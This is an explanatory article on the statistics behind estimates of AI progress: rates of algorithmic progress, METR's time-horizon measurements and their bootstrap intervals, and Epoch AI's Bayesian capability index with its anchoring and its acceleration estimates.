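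### Fixing the effect of compute first

One way around collinearity is to estimate the effect of compute from models that share the same algorithms. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, did this with three families of Meta's Llama models. Models within a family differ in size but use the same training recipe, so the date plays no part in the comparison. The measure of performance is a capability score that combines 38 benchmarks:

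capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The model families give k, the effect of compute, and b then measures the quality of each model's algorithms. Among models at the capability frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year. With an average k of 0.168, algorithmic progress is e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6× a year.

| Family used to estimate k | k | Progress per year (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.18 | 5× (2× to 10×) |
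| Llama 2 | 0.20 | 4× (1× to 10×) |
| Llama 3.1 | 0.12 | 20× (7× to 50×) |

Each interval covers the uncertainty in the trend of b but treats k as known exactly, although k matters more. The correction for compute depends on only twelve models, four from each family. Ho, Denain and colleagues are suspicious of the Llama 3.1 result but found no strong reason to exclude it. They give an overall range of 1× to 50×.

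They also redefined the frontier as the models with the best algorithms at each date, instead of the most capable ones, which raised the central estimate to 9× a year. The two frontiers contain different models, since a very capable model may owe its position to a large compute budget rather than to its algorithms.

### Catching up at 16× or 60× a year

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (Scher, 2025) gives a much higher estimate. It measures how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls. Scher chose a series of scores on an index of ten benchmarks. For each score, Scher listed the models from 2023 to 2025 that reached it with less compute than any earlier model, and fitted a line to their compute. The median decline was 16× a year. A weighted average, with weights Scher chose by judgment, was 57×, rounded to 60× in the title.

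The gap between the two figures shows how sensitive the average is to individual scores, which gave rates from about 2× to 30,000× a year. The fastest rate is for a score of 45, where the series covers seven months and begins with xAI's Grok 3. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Epoch AI estimates took far less compute, followed about a week later. Without the score of 45, the weighted average falls from 57× to 25×. Scher dropped models one at a time and concluded that outliers were not the main cause of the fast rates. The median also stayed at 16× without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1-405B.

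Errors in the compute estimates matter more here than in an ordinary trend because the method picks the model that used the least compute at each level, which favors models with underestimated compute. Early versions of the analysis gave rates such as 200× a year because of a couple of models whose figures Scher now believes were wrong.

Catching up to the best models is also easier than improving on them. A developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, a technique called distillation, and the larger model's compute usually isn't counted. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the capabilities of the BERT language model with 3% of its training compute. Ho, Denain and colleagues tried to exclude distilled models from their main estimate. Scher includes them, reasoning that developers will normally use existing models to train new ones. Including them is reasonable for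 predicting how soon others can reproduce a capability, but the resulting estimate is much less useful for predicting how fast the best models would improve if compute stopped growing.

Commenters on Scher's post also objected that developers increasingly tune their models to benchmarks and that the method ignores the extra compute reasoning models use to answer. Scher accepts the first objection as a limitation and considers the second minor because running a model for a given task is usually cheap. Scher's overall estimate is 20× a year, with an 80% interval of 2× to 200×.

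### Gains that depend on scale

All the estimates so far express a year's progress as a single factor, as if it were the same for small and large models. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested this in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs. In small models, all the changes they tested, including the move to transformers from LSTMs (the leading earlier design for language), together cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.9. The savings from each change on its own multiply to 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

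The advantage of transformers over LSTMs grew with scale. Transformers needed 7.9 times less compute to reach an easy loss target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extending the fitted curves to a typical notable model of 2023, at 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, gives a 3,360-fold total gain in compute efficiency since 2012, or 2.1× a year. At 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same eleven years of innovations would give only about a 20-fold gain, or 1.3× a year.

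Measured algorithmic progress also depends on the reference design. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts transformers. Their efficiency advantage over LSTMs grows about 63% a year because the models get bigger, but their advantage over ordinary transformers stays at 2×, so measured progress against that reference is zero.

Ho and colleagues had warned in 2024 that some innovations might bring little or no benefit at small scale. They also tested equations that let the effect of scale change over time, and found that such changes contributed little. This result is weak evidence against Gundlach and colleagues, because gains that depend on scale are hard to distinguish from gains that come with time when scale grows over time.

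The main objection to the new result is that it extrapolates far beyond its experiments. Epoch AI's review points out that the LSTM experiments stayed below 10¹⁷ FLOP, about five orders of magnitude less than the models to which the result is applied. Gundlach and colleagues acknowledge that the totals could be sensitive to the LSTM exponent, and that better-tuned LSTMs might narrow the gap.

### Where the estimates really disagree

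| Estimate | Performance held fixed | What counts as progress | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Predicting text | Pre-training only | 3× |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | Combined benchmark score | Mostly pre-training, without distilled models | 6× |
| Scher, 2023–2025 | Average of ten benchmarks | Catching up by any means | 16× to 60× |
| Gundlach and colleagues, 2012–2023 | Predicting text | Selected innovations, compared with LSTMs | 2.1× |

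The 3× and 60× figures can both be right because they cover different years and kinds of performance, and only the higher one fully counts help from existing models. Agreement between figures doesn't necessarily confirm them, either. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists three similar halving times: 8 months from the 2024 study of pre-training, 6 months from a guess by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and 7½ months from the result in *The Price of Progress* for the cost of running models, adjusted for cheaper hardware.

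Whitfill and the 2024 study disagree about the same quantity, since both concern the compute needed to predict text equally well. Gundlach and colleagues differ from the 2024 study mostly in interpretation. Their total is within a factor of 6.5 of the 22,000-fold gain that study implies, but they attribute most of their total to two changes that became more valuable as compute grew.

In the February 2026 review, Anson Ho gives a best guess of 10× a year, counting all forms of training, with an 80% credible interval of 2× to 50×. At that rate, compute efficiency would have improved a millionfold in the nearly six years between GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, although the two designs are fairly similar. Ho thinks better data and scale-dependent gains both help explain this, but isn't sure they fully account for it.

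To avoid the bias from laboratories' own choices, Whitfill recommends running experiments that assign compute or algorithms at random, or finding an outside event that changed laboratories' compute but not the quality of their algorithms.

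## Time horizons, where every point has its own wide interval

A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long it takes skilled humans, that the model completes with a stated success rate, usually 50%. It exists only as the result of a statistical fit, unlike training compute, which the developer knows even if it doesn't publish the figure. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., 2025) introduced the measure for the evaluator METR and found that time horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Each model on METR's chart has its own interval, and the trend line has another.

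A five-hour horizon describes task difficulty, measured by the time a task takes a skilled person with no prior knowledge of the project. It does not mean that a model can work alone for five hours. Models usually finish a task much faster than people do.

### From pass or fail to a horizon

METR's January 2026 task suite, Time Horizon 1.1, has 228 tasks in 79 families of similar tasks. Most involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity, and a program can score the results. The shortest take a person about a second, and none takes more than 30 hours.

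METR pays professionals to attempt the tasks, times them, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of the tasks had no valid measurement, and for these METR uses an expert's estimate instead. Each model then attempts each task six to eight times, and METR scores each attempt as a pass or a fail.

For each model, METR fits a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that gives the probability of success at each task length:

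success probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

Here t is the human time for the task, and the fit chooses h and β. When t equals h the probability is 50%, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how fast success falls as tasks get longer. The fit gives each task a weight of one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 tasks counts four times as much as a single task, not 16 times. Solving the equation for a success rate of 80% gives the second horizon that METR publishes:

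- 50% horizon = h
- 80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR first measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in December 2025. *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, in The Decoder, reported a 50% horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes (289 minutes) and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. On a logistic curve fitted to the log of task length, these horizons imply a slope of ln 4 / ln(289/27), or about 0.58. Each doubling of task length therefore cuts the odds of success by a third.

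| Human time for the task | Predicted success |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 96% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 71% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 8 hours | 43% |
| 24 hours | 28% |

The curve is so shallow that tasks have to become more than ten times as long for success to fall from 80% to 50%. Both horizons come from the same two fitted numbers, so the 80% horizon is not a separate measurement. As one of the method's main developers explains for METR, improving on very hard tasks can lower a model's 80% horizon because it flattens the curve.

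A 50% success rate is an average over tasks on which a model's success rate varies a lot. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the page where METR posts new measurements, gives the example of OpenAI's GPT-5, which has a time horizon of around 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

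### Redrawing families, tasks and attempts

METR computes its intervals with a hierarchical bootstrap. In each round, it draws task families at random with replacement, then tasks within each chosen family, then attempts within each chosen task. It recomputes the weights, fits the curve again and records the horizon. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. Epoch AI usually publishes 90% intervals, which would be a little narrower for the same data.

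The order of the draws matters because attempts at one task are not independent evidence. Eight attempts at each of 228 tasks make 1,824 results. Redrawing only the attempts would give a narrow interval, but it would show only how much the horizon varies when the same model takes the same test again. Redrawing families and tasks is more useful because it shows how much the horizon would change with another set of tasks of the same kind. METR finds that the choice of tasks alone often makes the horizon uncertain by a factor of two in each direction.

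For Claude Opus 4.5, the first published 95% interval ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. METR's author wrote of having no idea whether the true horizon was 3.5 or 6.5 hours. In January 2026, METR enlarged the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and remeasured 14 models. The table gives some of the results in minutes. (For Opus 4.5 on the old suite, METR's January figures differ slightly from the first announcement.)

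| Model | 170 tasks (95% interval) | 228 tasks (95% interval) | Upper end divided by lower end, old and new |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5 to 10.3) | 3.5 (1.6 to 6.9) | 4.1, 4.3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28 to 94) | 60 (32 to 106) | 3.4, 3.3 |
| o3 | 94 (48 to 165) | 121 (74 to 201) | 3.4, 2.7 |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68 to 281) | 214 (117 to 480) | 4.1, 4.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110 to 1,268) | 320 (170 to 729) | 11.5, 4.3 |

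The enlarged suite has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, up from 14. The additional long tasks narrowed Opus 4.5's interval the most, lowering its upper end from 4.4 to 2.3 times the estimate. For GPT-5 and the older models, the relative width of the interval changed much less.

### Why the interval widens near the longest tasks

Tasks that a model solves about half the time are the most useful for estimating its 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.6, released in early 2026, succeeded 98% of the time on the 82 tasks shorter than about four minutes, so another 82 such tasks would barely improve the estimate of its horizon.

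A shallow curve makes the problem worse. With the slope of 0.58 from the worked example, raising the success rate near the crossing point from 50% to 60% doubles the horizon. With only 25 independent tasks of about that length, the standard error of the success rate would also be 10 percentage points. The fitted curve also uses results from shorter and longer tasks, which reduces the error, but few longer tasks are available for the strongest models.

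In some bootstrap rounds, the model solved most of the long tasks drawn. The fitted curve is then above 50% even at the longest task in the sample, so the horizon is extrapolated to lengths where METR has no data. In rounds where the model failed most of the long tasks drawn, the horizon falls within the lengths that the suite covers well. The interval therefore extends much further above the estimate than below it.

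The journalist Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, with an interval of 5 to 66 hours. The upper end is more than twice the length of any task in the suite, so it is best read as a sign that the tasks could not set an upper limit. The Decoder reported that METR had said the 20-hour upper end for Opus 4.5 was probably noise. In May 2026, when METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the existing suite.

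Adding longer tasks narrows the published interval, but it also makes the result depend more on estimated task lengths, and the bootstrap does not account for errors in those estimates. People rarely complete such long tasks under timed conditions. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and estimated the rest.

### Comparing models that took the same tasks

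Two models' time horizons can differ clearly even when their intervals overlap heavily, because most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks, and both models were tested on the same ones. If those tasks happen to be easy for their recorded lengths, both horizons will be too high, and much of this error cancels when the two are compared.

Let σ_A and σ_B be the standard errors of the logarithms of the two horizons, and ρ the correlation between their errors. Then

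standard error of the difference = √(σ_A² + σ_B² − 2ρσ_Aσ_B)

Suppose model A has a horizon of 60 minutes with an interval of 30 to 120, and model B has a horizon of 108 minutes with an interval of 54 to 216. B's horizon is 1.8 times A's. If the errors were independent, the 95% interval for that ratio would run from 0.7 to 4.8, and B might be the weaker model. If the errors had a correlation of 0.8, the interval would run from 1.2 to 2.8, and B would be clearly ahead, even though the separate intervals are unchanged.

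METR ran o3 on the same tasks with its old testing software, Vivaria, and its new software, Inspect. The horizons were 94 minutes (49 to 171) with Vivaria and 78 minutes (39 to 150) with Inspect. Although these intervals overlap heavily, METR compared the scores task by task and found that o3 did significantly better with Vivaria. GPT-4o showed the same pattern.

METR runs the bootstrap separately for each model, so its published intervals contain no information about ρ. To get an interval for the ratio of two models' time horizons, an analyst has to draw one set of tasks in each round, estimate both horizons from it and record their ratio. Epoch AI did much the same when it compared two compute trends fitted to the same models. The method's author says that intervals for comparisons are "a bit smaller" than the separate ones, which suggests only a moderate gain in precision. He sees little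 point in asking whether a new model is 10% or 20% above the previous best. The gain is smallest when the two models succeed on different kinds of tasks.

### Choices that the bootstrap holds fixed

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program. The program had penalized steep slopes (regularization), which made every curve too shallow. Removing the penalty lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%. A bootstrap could not have revealed the mistake because the program applied the same penalty in every round, just as the faulty stopping rule in the Chinchilla analysis affected every refit.

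Later that month, METR published a study of other choices that could change the results. It focused on Opus 4.6, then the model with the longest horizon, because the data constrain its curve the least.

A model's estimated time horizon depends partly on the shape of the curve fitted to its results. A logistic curve predicts near-certain success on very short tasks, but models occasionally fail even those. The fitting method heavily penalizes confident predictions that turn out wrong, so a few failures on easy tasks flatten the whole curve and move the 50% point to longer tasks. METR tested this by changing the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Although this change only improved the model's results, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than 2 hours.

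METR then tried about a dozen alternatives, including curves that allow for some failures on trivial tasks and methods that assume no particular shape. For recent models, reasonable alternatives lowered the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. METR also tested how well the alternatives predicted each model's results on task families left out of the fit. The most accurate alternative was a logistic curve with the same slope for every model, which would put Opus 4.6 at a little over 8 hours.

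Nguyen and Fithian confirmed that using a shared slope gives better predictions than METR's standard method, and they improved on the shared-slope approach by letting difficulty rise unevenly with the time a task takes people. They found that tasks taking people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks taking 30 minutes. An increase in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 therefore represents much less progress than an increase from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold.

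The 80% horizons are more contested. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, a Bayesian reanalysis from 2026, argues that they are roughly ten times too high, because tasks of the same length vary in difficulty and the hard ones lower the horizon. But METR fits its curve to the pooled results of easy and hard tasks, so the curve should already reflect much of this variation. METR's alternatives mostly raise the 80% horizons.

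**Public tasks.** About 15% of the suite is public, so a model might have seen those tasks in training. When METR used only the private tasks, most 50% horizons changed by no more than 5–10%, but Opus 4.6's fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Nearly all of the drop came from five tasks that METR had taken from RE-Bench, a benchmark of machine-learning research. On four of them, Opus 4.5's success rates were between 0% and 50%, while Opus 4.6's were between 86% and 100%.

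Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and METR found no sign of memorization in simple checks. Opus 4.6 also does especially well on other optimization tasks. METR's explanation, that a handful of tasks can greatly affect a horizon, is plausible. It means that a different but equally reasonable suite could have given a much lower figure.

**Noise in the human times.** METR estimates that 80% of individual timed attempts fall within about a factor of 3 of a task's true length, and that 80% of expert estimates fall within a factor of 4. These errors don't simply average out, because the tasks with the longest recorded times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high. A model that solves them therefore looks more capable than it is. Capping recorded times at eight hours reduced recent 50% horizons by 10–15%.

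METR also used SIMEX, short for "simulate and extrapolate". METR couldn't remove the noise from the recorded times, so it added more and measured how the horizon changed. It created 200 data sets for each level of added noise and fitted the horizon to each one. It then fitted a curve to the relationship between noise and horizon, and extended that curve back to where the noise would be zero.

This correction lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes. But in METR's simulations, adding about as much noise as the data already contained raised the horizon by anywhere from 0% to 150%. Reversing those increases would mean lowering the horizon by between 0% and 60%, and METR could not rule out any value in that range.

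The next table also includes results from *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), which reanalyzed METR's data treating the human times as uncertain.

| Source of error | Effect on 50% horizons | In METR's published interval? |
|---|---|---|
| Which tasks the suite contains | Often a factor of 2 either way | Yes |
| Regularization mistake | Correction lowered recent ones by up to 20% | No |
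| Shape of the success curve | Up to 35% lower for recent models | No |
| Use of public tasks | 40% lower for Opus 4.6 without them | Partly |
| Noise in human times | 0% to 60% lower for the strongest models | No |
| Leaving out failed human attempts | 28% to 47% higher if included | No |

The interval also covers random variation between individual attempts. The entry for public tasks is "partly" because some bootstrap rounds leave out RE-Bench tasks by chance, so the interval reflects how much the result depends on them, but it would not reflect an unfair advantage on every public task.

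METR concludes that reasonable choices generally keep the estimates inside the published intervals. This is only weak reassurance, because each alternative estimate has its own uncertainty. With only private tasks and the SIMEX correction, the estimates for Opus 4.6 from four different curves range from 5 hours 9 minutes to 5 hours 36 minutes, just above the published lower end of 5 hours. An interval with the same proportions around those estimates would reach down to about 2 hours. Counting attempts in which people gave up or failed could raise the estimates, since a failure after ten hours suggests that the task takes longer than that. METR ignores these attempts, and its author replies that people often failed for unrelated reasons.

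These confidence intervals do not account for how time horizons differ between types of work. METR has found that horizons for using a computer by sight are 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software tasks.

### The critics' case

Critics complain both that METR's intervals are too wide to be useful and that its chart makes the results look too precise. In April 2026, some pointed out that the intervals for GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet overlap substantially, although the later model is obviously more capable. They also objected that the chart cut off the top of the interval for Opus 4.6, so readers could not tell that the model might be far above the trend line.

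A METR researcher agreed that the intervals were large but replied that they mostly reflect uncertainty about the task suite, so differences between models are generally significant. This largely answers the complaint about GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researcher did not dispute the problem with the chart and thought METR probably needed a better way to present the uncertainty.

METR also accepted that it had too few long tasks. The critics thought money would easily fix this, but METR replied that money was not the only obstacle to building them. One new set, made with Epoch AI, was less representative than the existing tasks, and models had partly mastered it before it was finished.

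*How to game the METR plot* argues that too much depends on 14 tasks in the range of lengths that mattered most in 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks of one to two hours and on none of two to four hours. Read directly, those success rates put its 50% horizon near two hours, but the logistic curve gave 59 minutes. METR's published interval for the model, 28 to 94 minutes, also excludes two hours.

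That gap again shows that the interval leaves out uncertainty about the curve's shape. Two hours is not necessarily the better estimate, because with so few tasks a run of failures could be chance. Fitting a smooth curve to results from the whole suite limits the influence of such runs.

### From uncertain points to a doubling time

METR estimates the trend with a log-linear fit of time horizon against release date, using only models that were state of the art when they were released. It estimates the horizons without using release dates, so the method does not build exponential growth into those estimates.

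The trend can be much more certain than its points because the horizons cover a wide range. Between GPT-4 and Claude Opus 4.5, the measured horizon rose from 3.5 to 320 minutes, or six and a half doublings. A factor-of-two error in one model's horizon is only one doubling, and the trend line averages over many models.

As with estimates of training compute, an error that affects every horizon equally shifts the line without changing its slope. In ErnestScribbler's reanalysis, a systematic error in human times as large as the spread between individual people moved the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Allowing for random uncertainty in the times widened the horizons' intervals by 14%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version.

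Errors that grow with task length are more serious. METR's author credits a colleague, Tom Cunningham, with pointing out that METR might misjudge how much progress accelerated in 2025 if its estimates for long tasks were systematically too high or too low. Suppose the oldest horizons were correct and the error grew steadily until the newest were twice their true values. One of the measured doublings would then be false. The trend from 2019 to late 2025 contains 12 or 13 doublings, so removing one would lengthen the doubling time from 196 days to about 213. The trend since 2024 contains only about eight, so its doubling time would rise from 89 days to just over 100.

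True growth could also be faster than measured. METR's stronger professionals may have attempted the harder tasks, which would make the recorded times for those tasks too short. ErnestScribbler could not test whether this happened.

METR computes its intervals for the doubling time by resampling task families, tasks and attempts, so they show how much the estimate might change with new tasks. The resampling keeps the start date and the choice of models fixed, although both affect the estimate a great deal.

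### From 7 months to 3.6 months

In March 2025, METR first estimated that time horizons were doubling about every 7 months. The table shows METR's estimates from January 2026, when it compared the old and new suites, and its latest estimate, from November 2026. METR gave no intervals for the trends since 2024.

| Tasks | Models | Doubling time (interval) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 tasks | Since 2019 | 196 days (162 to 223) | 3.6× |
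| 170 tasks | Since 2023 | 165 days (129 to 211) | 4.6× |
| 228 tasks | Since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9× |
| 170 tasks | Since 2024 | 109 days | 10× |
| 228 tasks | Since 2024 | 89 days | 17× |
| New, harder tasks | November 2026 estimate | 3.6 months, or about 110 days | 10× |

METR still described 196 days as 7 months, though it is closer to six and a half. The new suite could not change this long-run figure much, because METR reused the old measurements for the three models from before 2023.

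METR removed 15 tasks, added 73 and revised 53, which shortened the estimated doubling time for models since 2023 from 165 days to 131. Time horizon estimates fell by 35% and 57% for two versions of GPT-4, and rose by 55% for GPT-5 and 11% for Opus 4.5. The trend line became steeper because its early end fell and its late end rose. The old and new trends also used slightly different sets of models.

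The new figure of 131 days is just inside the old interval, which began at 129. But METR points out that this interval describes what might happen with an entirely new set of tasks, and about two-thirds of the tasks in the new suite came from the old one. Estimates that share so many tasks should agree more closely than the interval suggests. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, in which case the two suites measure slightly different trends. Bootstrapping a single suite can't capture that difference.

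The Bayesian reanalysis estimates a doubling time of 4.3 months, almost the same as METR's 131 days. Its credible interval of 3.7 to 5.1 months is too narrow because the analysis treats human completion times as known. Both analyses use METR's tasks, so their agreement is a check only on the statistics.

Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (METR, November 2026) that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks, well past the 16 hours at which the previous task suite became unreliable.

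The doubling times of 7 months and 3.6 months are not comparable, so they do not show that progress became twice as fast in twenty months. Much of the apparent change comes from no longer averaging recent growth with the slower growth of earlier years. For models since 2024, the original suite had already given 109 days, or 3.6 months, and the enlarged suite had given 89 days. Compared with those figures, the November estimate shows no further acceleration.

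There is still good evidence that growth sped up at some point. On the original suite, the doubling time since 2024 is far below the lower bound of the interval for the trend since 2019, and both sets of horizons come from the same tasks and method. When Kwa and colleagues introduced the measure, they already noted that growth might have been faster in 2024.

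## Capability indices and the problem of the scale

METR had to extend its task suite because models became too capable for it, and most benchmarks have the same problem. According to Epoch AI, they tend to saturate within one to three years, meaning that the best models score too close to the maximum for the benchmark to distinguish between them. GPT-4 scored 92% in March 2023 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, but only 1% on OTIS Mock AIME, a set of competition problems. GPT-5 scored 91% on OTIS Mock AIME in August 2025, and 27% on the harder FrontierMath. None of the three tests can measure progress over the whole period from GPT-4 to GPT-5.

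The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts results from many benchmarks on one scale. It can link two benchmarks if some models have taken both, since those models' scores show how much harder one benchmark is than the other. The index was developed from the capability score that Ho, Denain and colleagues used to estimate algorithmic progress.

Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks* lists 59 benchmarks and reports scores for 264 models. Before fitting, Epoch AI rescales multiple-choice tests so that random guessing scores zero, and corrects for known mistakes in the questions. The first version of FrontierMath had errors in 43% of its problems outside the hardest tier, so a raw score of 57% on those problems counts as full marks.

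### From benchmark scores to one number

The index assumes that a model's score on a benchmark depends on the gap between the model's capability and the benchmark's difficulty. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the equation:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and α is the benchmark's slope. When C equals D, the expected score is 50%. METR's success curve has the same shape, with the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty.

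WeirdML, a test of machine-learning programming, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an ECI of 150 is 4.6 points above both:

- WeirdML: 0.08 × 4.6 = 0.37, which gives an expected score of 59%
- ARC-AGI: 0.21 × 4.6 = 0.97, which gives an expected score of 72%

Raising a score from 20% to 80% takes a gain of about 35 ECI points on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI. The fit uses these curves to estimate capability from scores, so a steeper benchmark gives more information about models near its difficulty. If scores on both benchmarks vary by 10 percentage points for reasons unrelated to capability, a single score near 50% locates a model to within about 5 ECI points (one standard deviation) on WeirdML and 2 on ARC-AGI.

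### The Bayesian version

Epoch AI bootstrapped the index's intervals until November 2026. In *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*, Álvarez and Barry (2026) replaced the bootstrap with a Bayesian model, which they say gives better-justified uncertainty estimates and allows direct comparisons between AI models.

Some of the old intervals were lopsided. Alibaba's Qwen3-Max had an estimate of 143.8 and a 90% interval from 140.5 to 157.8. The interval for Microsoft's Phi-4 was skewed the other way, extending 5.8 points below the estimate and only 1.3 above. This suggests that most bootstrap refits gave Phi-4 a lower score than the original data did, which is a sign of bias. Bootstraps also work poorly with few observations, and Epoch AI accepted models with as few as four scores.

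The Bayesian model estimates every capability, difficulty and slope together. Capabilities and difficulties have wide uniform priors, from −50 to 50 on the model's internal scale. Slopes have a log-normal prior whose spread is estimated from the data, so a benchmark with few results gets a slope close to the typical one. The method does not use release dates, so it does not build in a trend.

The model also needs a rule for how far actual scores stray from expected ones. Epoch AI uses a beta distribution, which only produces values between 0 and 1. If μ is the expected score and σ is the benchmark's noise level, then

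score ~ Beta(μκ, (1 − μ)κ), where κ = (1 − 4σ²) / 4σ²

This makes the standard deviation 2σ√(μ(1 − μ)). With σ at 0.1, the standard deviation is 10 percentage points when the expected score is 50% and 4.4 when it is 95%. A saturated benchmark is still less informative, because the curve flattens faster than the noise shrinks. On ARC-AGI, a score near 95% would locate a model to within about 4.4 ECI points, compared with 1.9 near 50%.

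The result is a large number of draws, each a complete set of plausible values. Epoch AI reports the mean of a model's draws as its ECI, and the 5th to 95th percentiles as a 90% credible interval. The interval is only as reliable as the priors and the equation. To compare two models, an analyst can calculate the difference between their scores in every draw. This accounts for the errors the scores share, which METR's separate intervals do not.

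Epoch AI records perfect scores as 99.9% because a beta distribution cannot produce a score of exactly 100%. Tim H (2026) points out in *Epoch's newly Bayesian ECI is sensitive to how 100% scores are clipped* that this small choice affects the results. The likelihood depends on the logarithm of a score's distance from 100%, which is −6.9 for a score of 99.9% but −9.2 for 99.99%, so recording perfect scores as 99.99% would tend to raise the capability estimates of the models that earned them. The data don't favor either cutoff, and the credible interval leaves out this uncertainty because it holds the cutoff fixed.

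The index also assumes that one number can describe a model's overall capability. In September 2026, Epoch AI gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 an ECI of 164. On a version of the index limited to software engineering, Fable 5.1 led by 167 to 164. The overall ranking depends on how many benchmarks of each kind the index contains, and the interval for a model's ECI is calculated with that mix held fixed.

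### Two models with no uncertainty

The internal scale has no natural zero or unit, so Epoch AI fixes two points on it. In every draw, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet is set to 130 and GPT-5 to 150:

ECI = 130 + 20 × (C − C_Sonnet) / (C_GPT-5 − C_Sonnet)

This definition leaves these two models without an interval, even though their capabilities aren't known exactly, and moves their uncertainty to all the other models. Suppose Sonnet is at 0 on the internal scale, GPT-5 at 2.0 and a newer model at 3.2, which gives the newer model an ECI of 162. If another draw puts GPT-5 at 2.2 and leaves the other two unchanged, the newer model's ECI falls to 159. The newer model would therefore have an interval even if its own position on the internal scale were known exactly.

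Every interval therefore describes a position relative to the anchors, and the scores of models close to the anchors tend to look more certain. In the scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026, which had the same anchors, GPT-5.1 scored 149.6, with an interval 2.3 points wide, and Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5, with an interval 6.4 points wide.

Anchoring also fixes part of the trend. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so the measured progress between them is always 17.7 points a year, regardless of benchmark results. If new results showed that GPT-5 was weaker than thought, its score would stay at 150 and other models' scores would change instead. Epoch AI's *FAQ* for the index therefore calls absolute slopes meaningless and says that only relative changes in slope indicate faster or slower progress.

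### Six, eleven or fourteen points a year

In late 2025, Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* estimated that frontier progress rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterward. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* calls the same change "a 90% acceleration", where 90% is the size of the speed-up, not a confidence level.

Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) then tested the finding more thoroughly. It compared eight curves, from a straight line to a hyperbola, on four measures: the ECI, METR's time horizons, a mathematics index and an index based on WeirdML. Each curve was fitted to the earlier models and scored on how well it predicted the following six months. This is a harder test than the random cross-validation in the 2024 analysis of training compute.

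On three of the four measures, the best predictions came from two straight lines, one for "reasoning" models and one for all others. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well on each measure, and Epoch AI concluded that it could not determine a precise growth rate. WeirdML showed no acceleration, though it had only about a year of data from before reasoning models.

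In September 2026, Epoch AI applied the two-line approach to newer data and reported gains of 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others. It sorted the models by hand, counting everything up to GPT-4.5 in February 2025 as non-reasoning, except for seven named models, and everything later as reasoning. It fitted each line only to models that set a record for their group.

The 90% interval for each rate comes from 500 bootstrap versions of the index, with the line refitted to each. It reflects uncertainty in the scores but not in the grouping, the starting model or the choice of straight lines. The first two rows of the table show how much the starting model matters.

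| Record-setting models | Points a year | 90% interval, treating scores as exact |
|---|---|---|
| 10 non-reasoning, from March 2023 | 6.4 | 4.2 to 8.6 |
| 9 non-reasoning, from February 2024 | 10.8 | 9.9 to 11.6 |
| 13 reasoning, from September 2024 | 14.2 | 13.0 to 15.3 |

The intervals in the table come from applying the ordinary slope formula, with the t multiplier, to the published scores. Those two rows differ only in whether they include GPT-4, and their intervals do not overlap. GPT-4 held the record for almost a year, so it sits alone at the left end of the line and strongly affects the slope. Without it, reasoning models appear to have progressed about 1.3 times as fast as the others, instead of 2.2 times.

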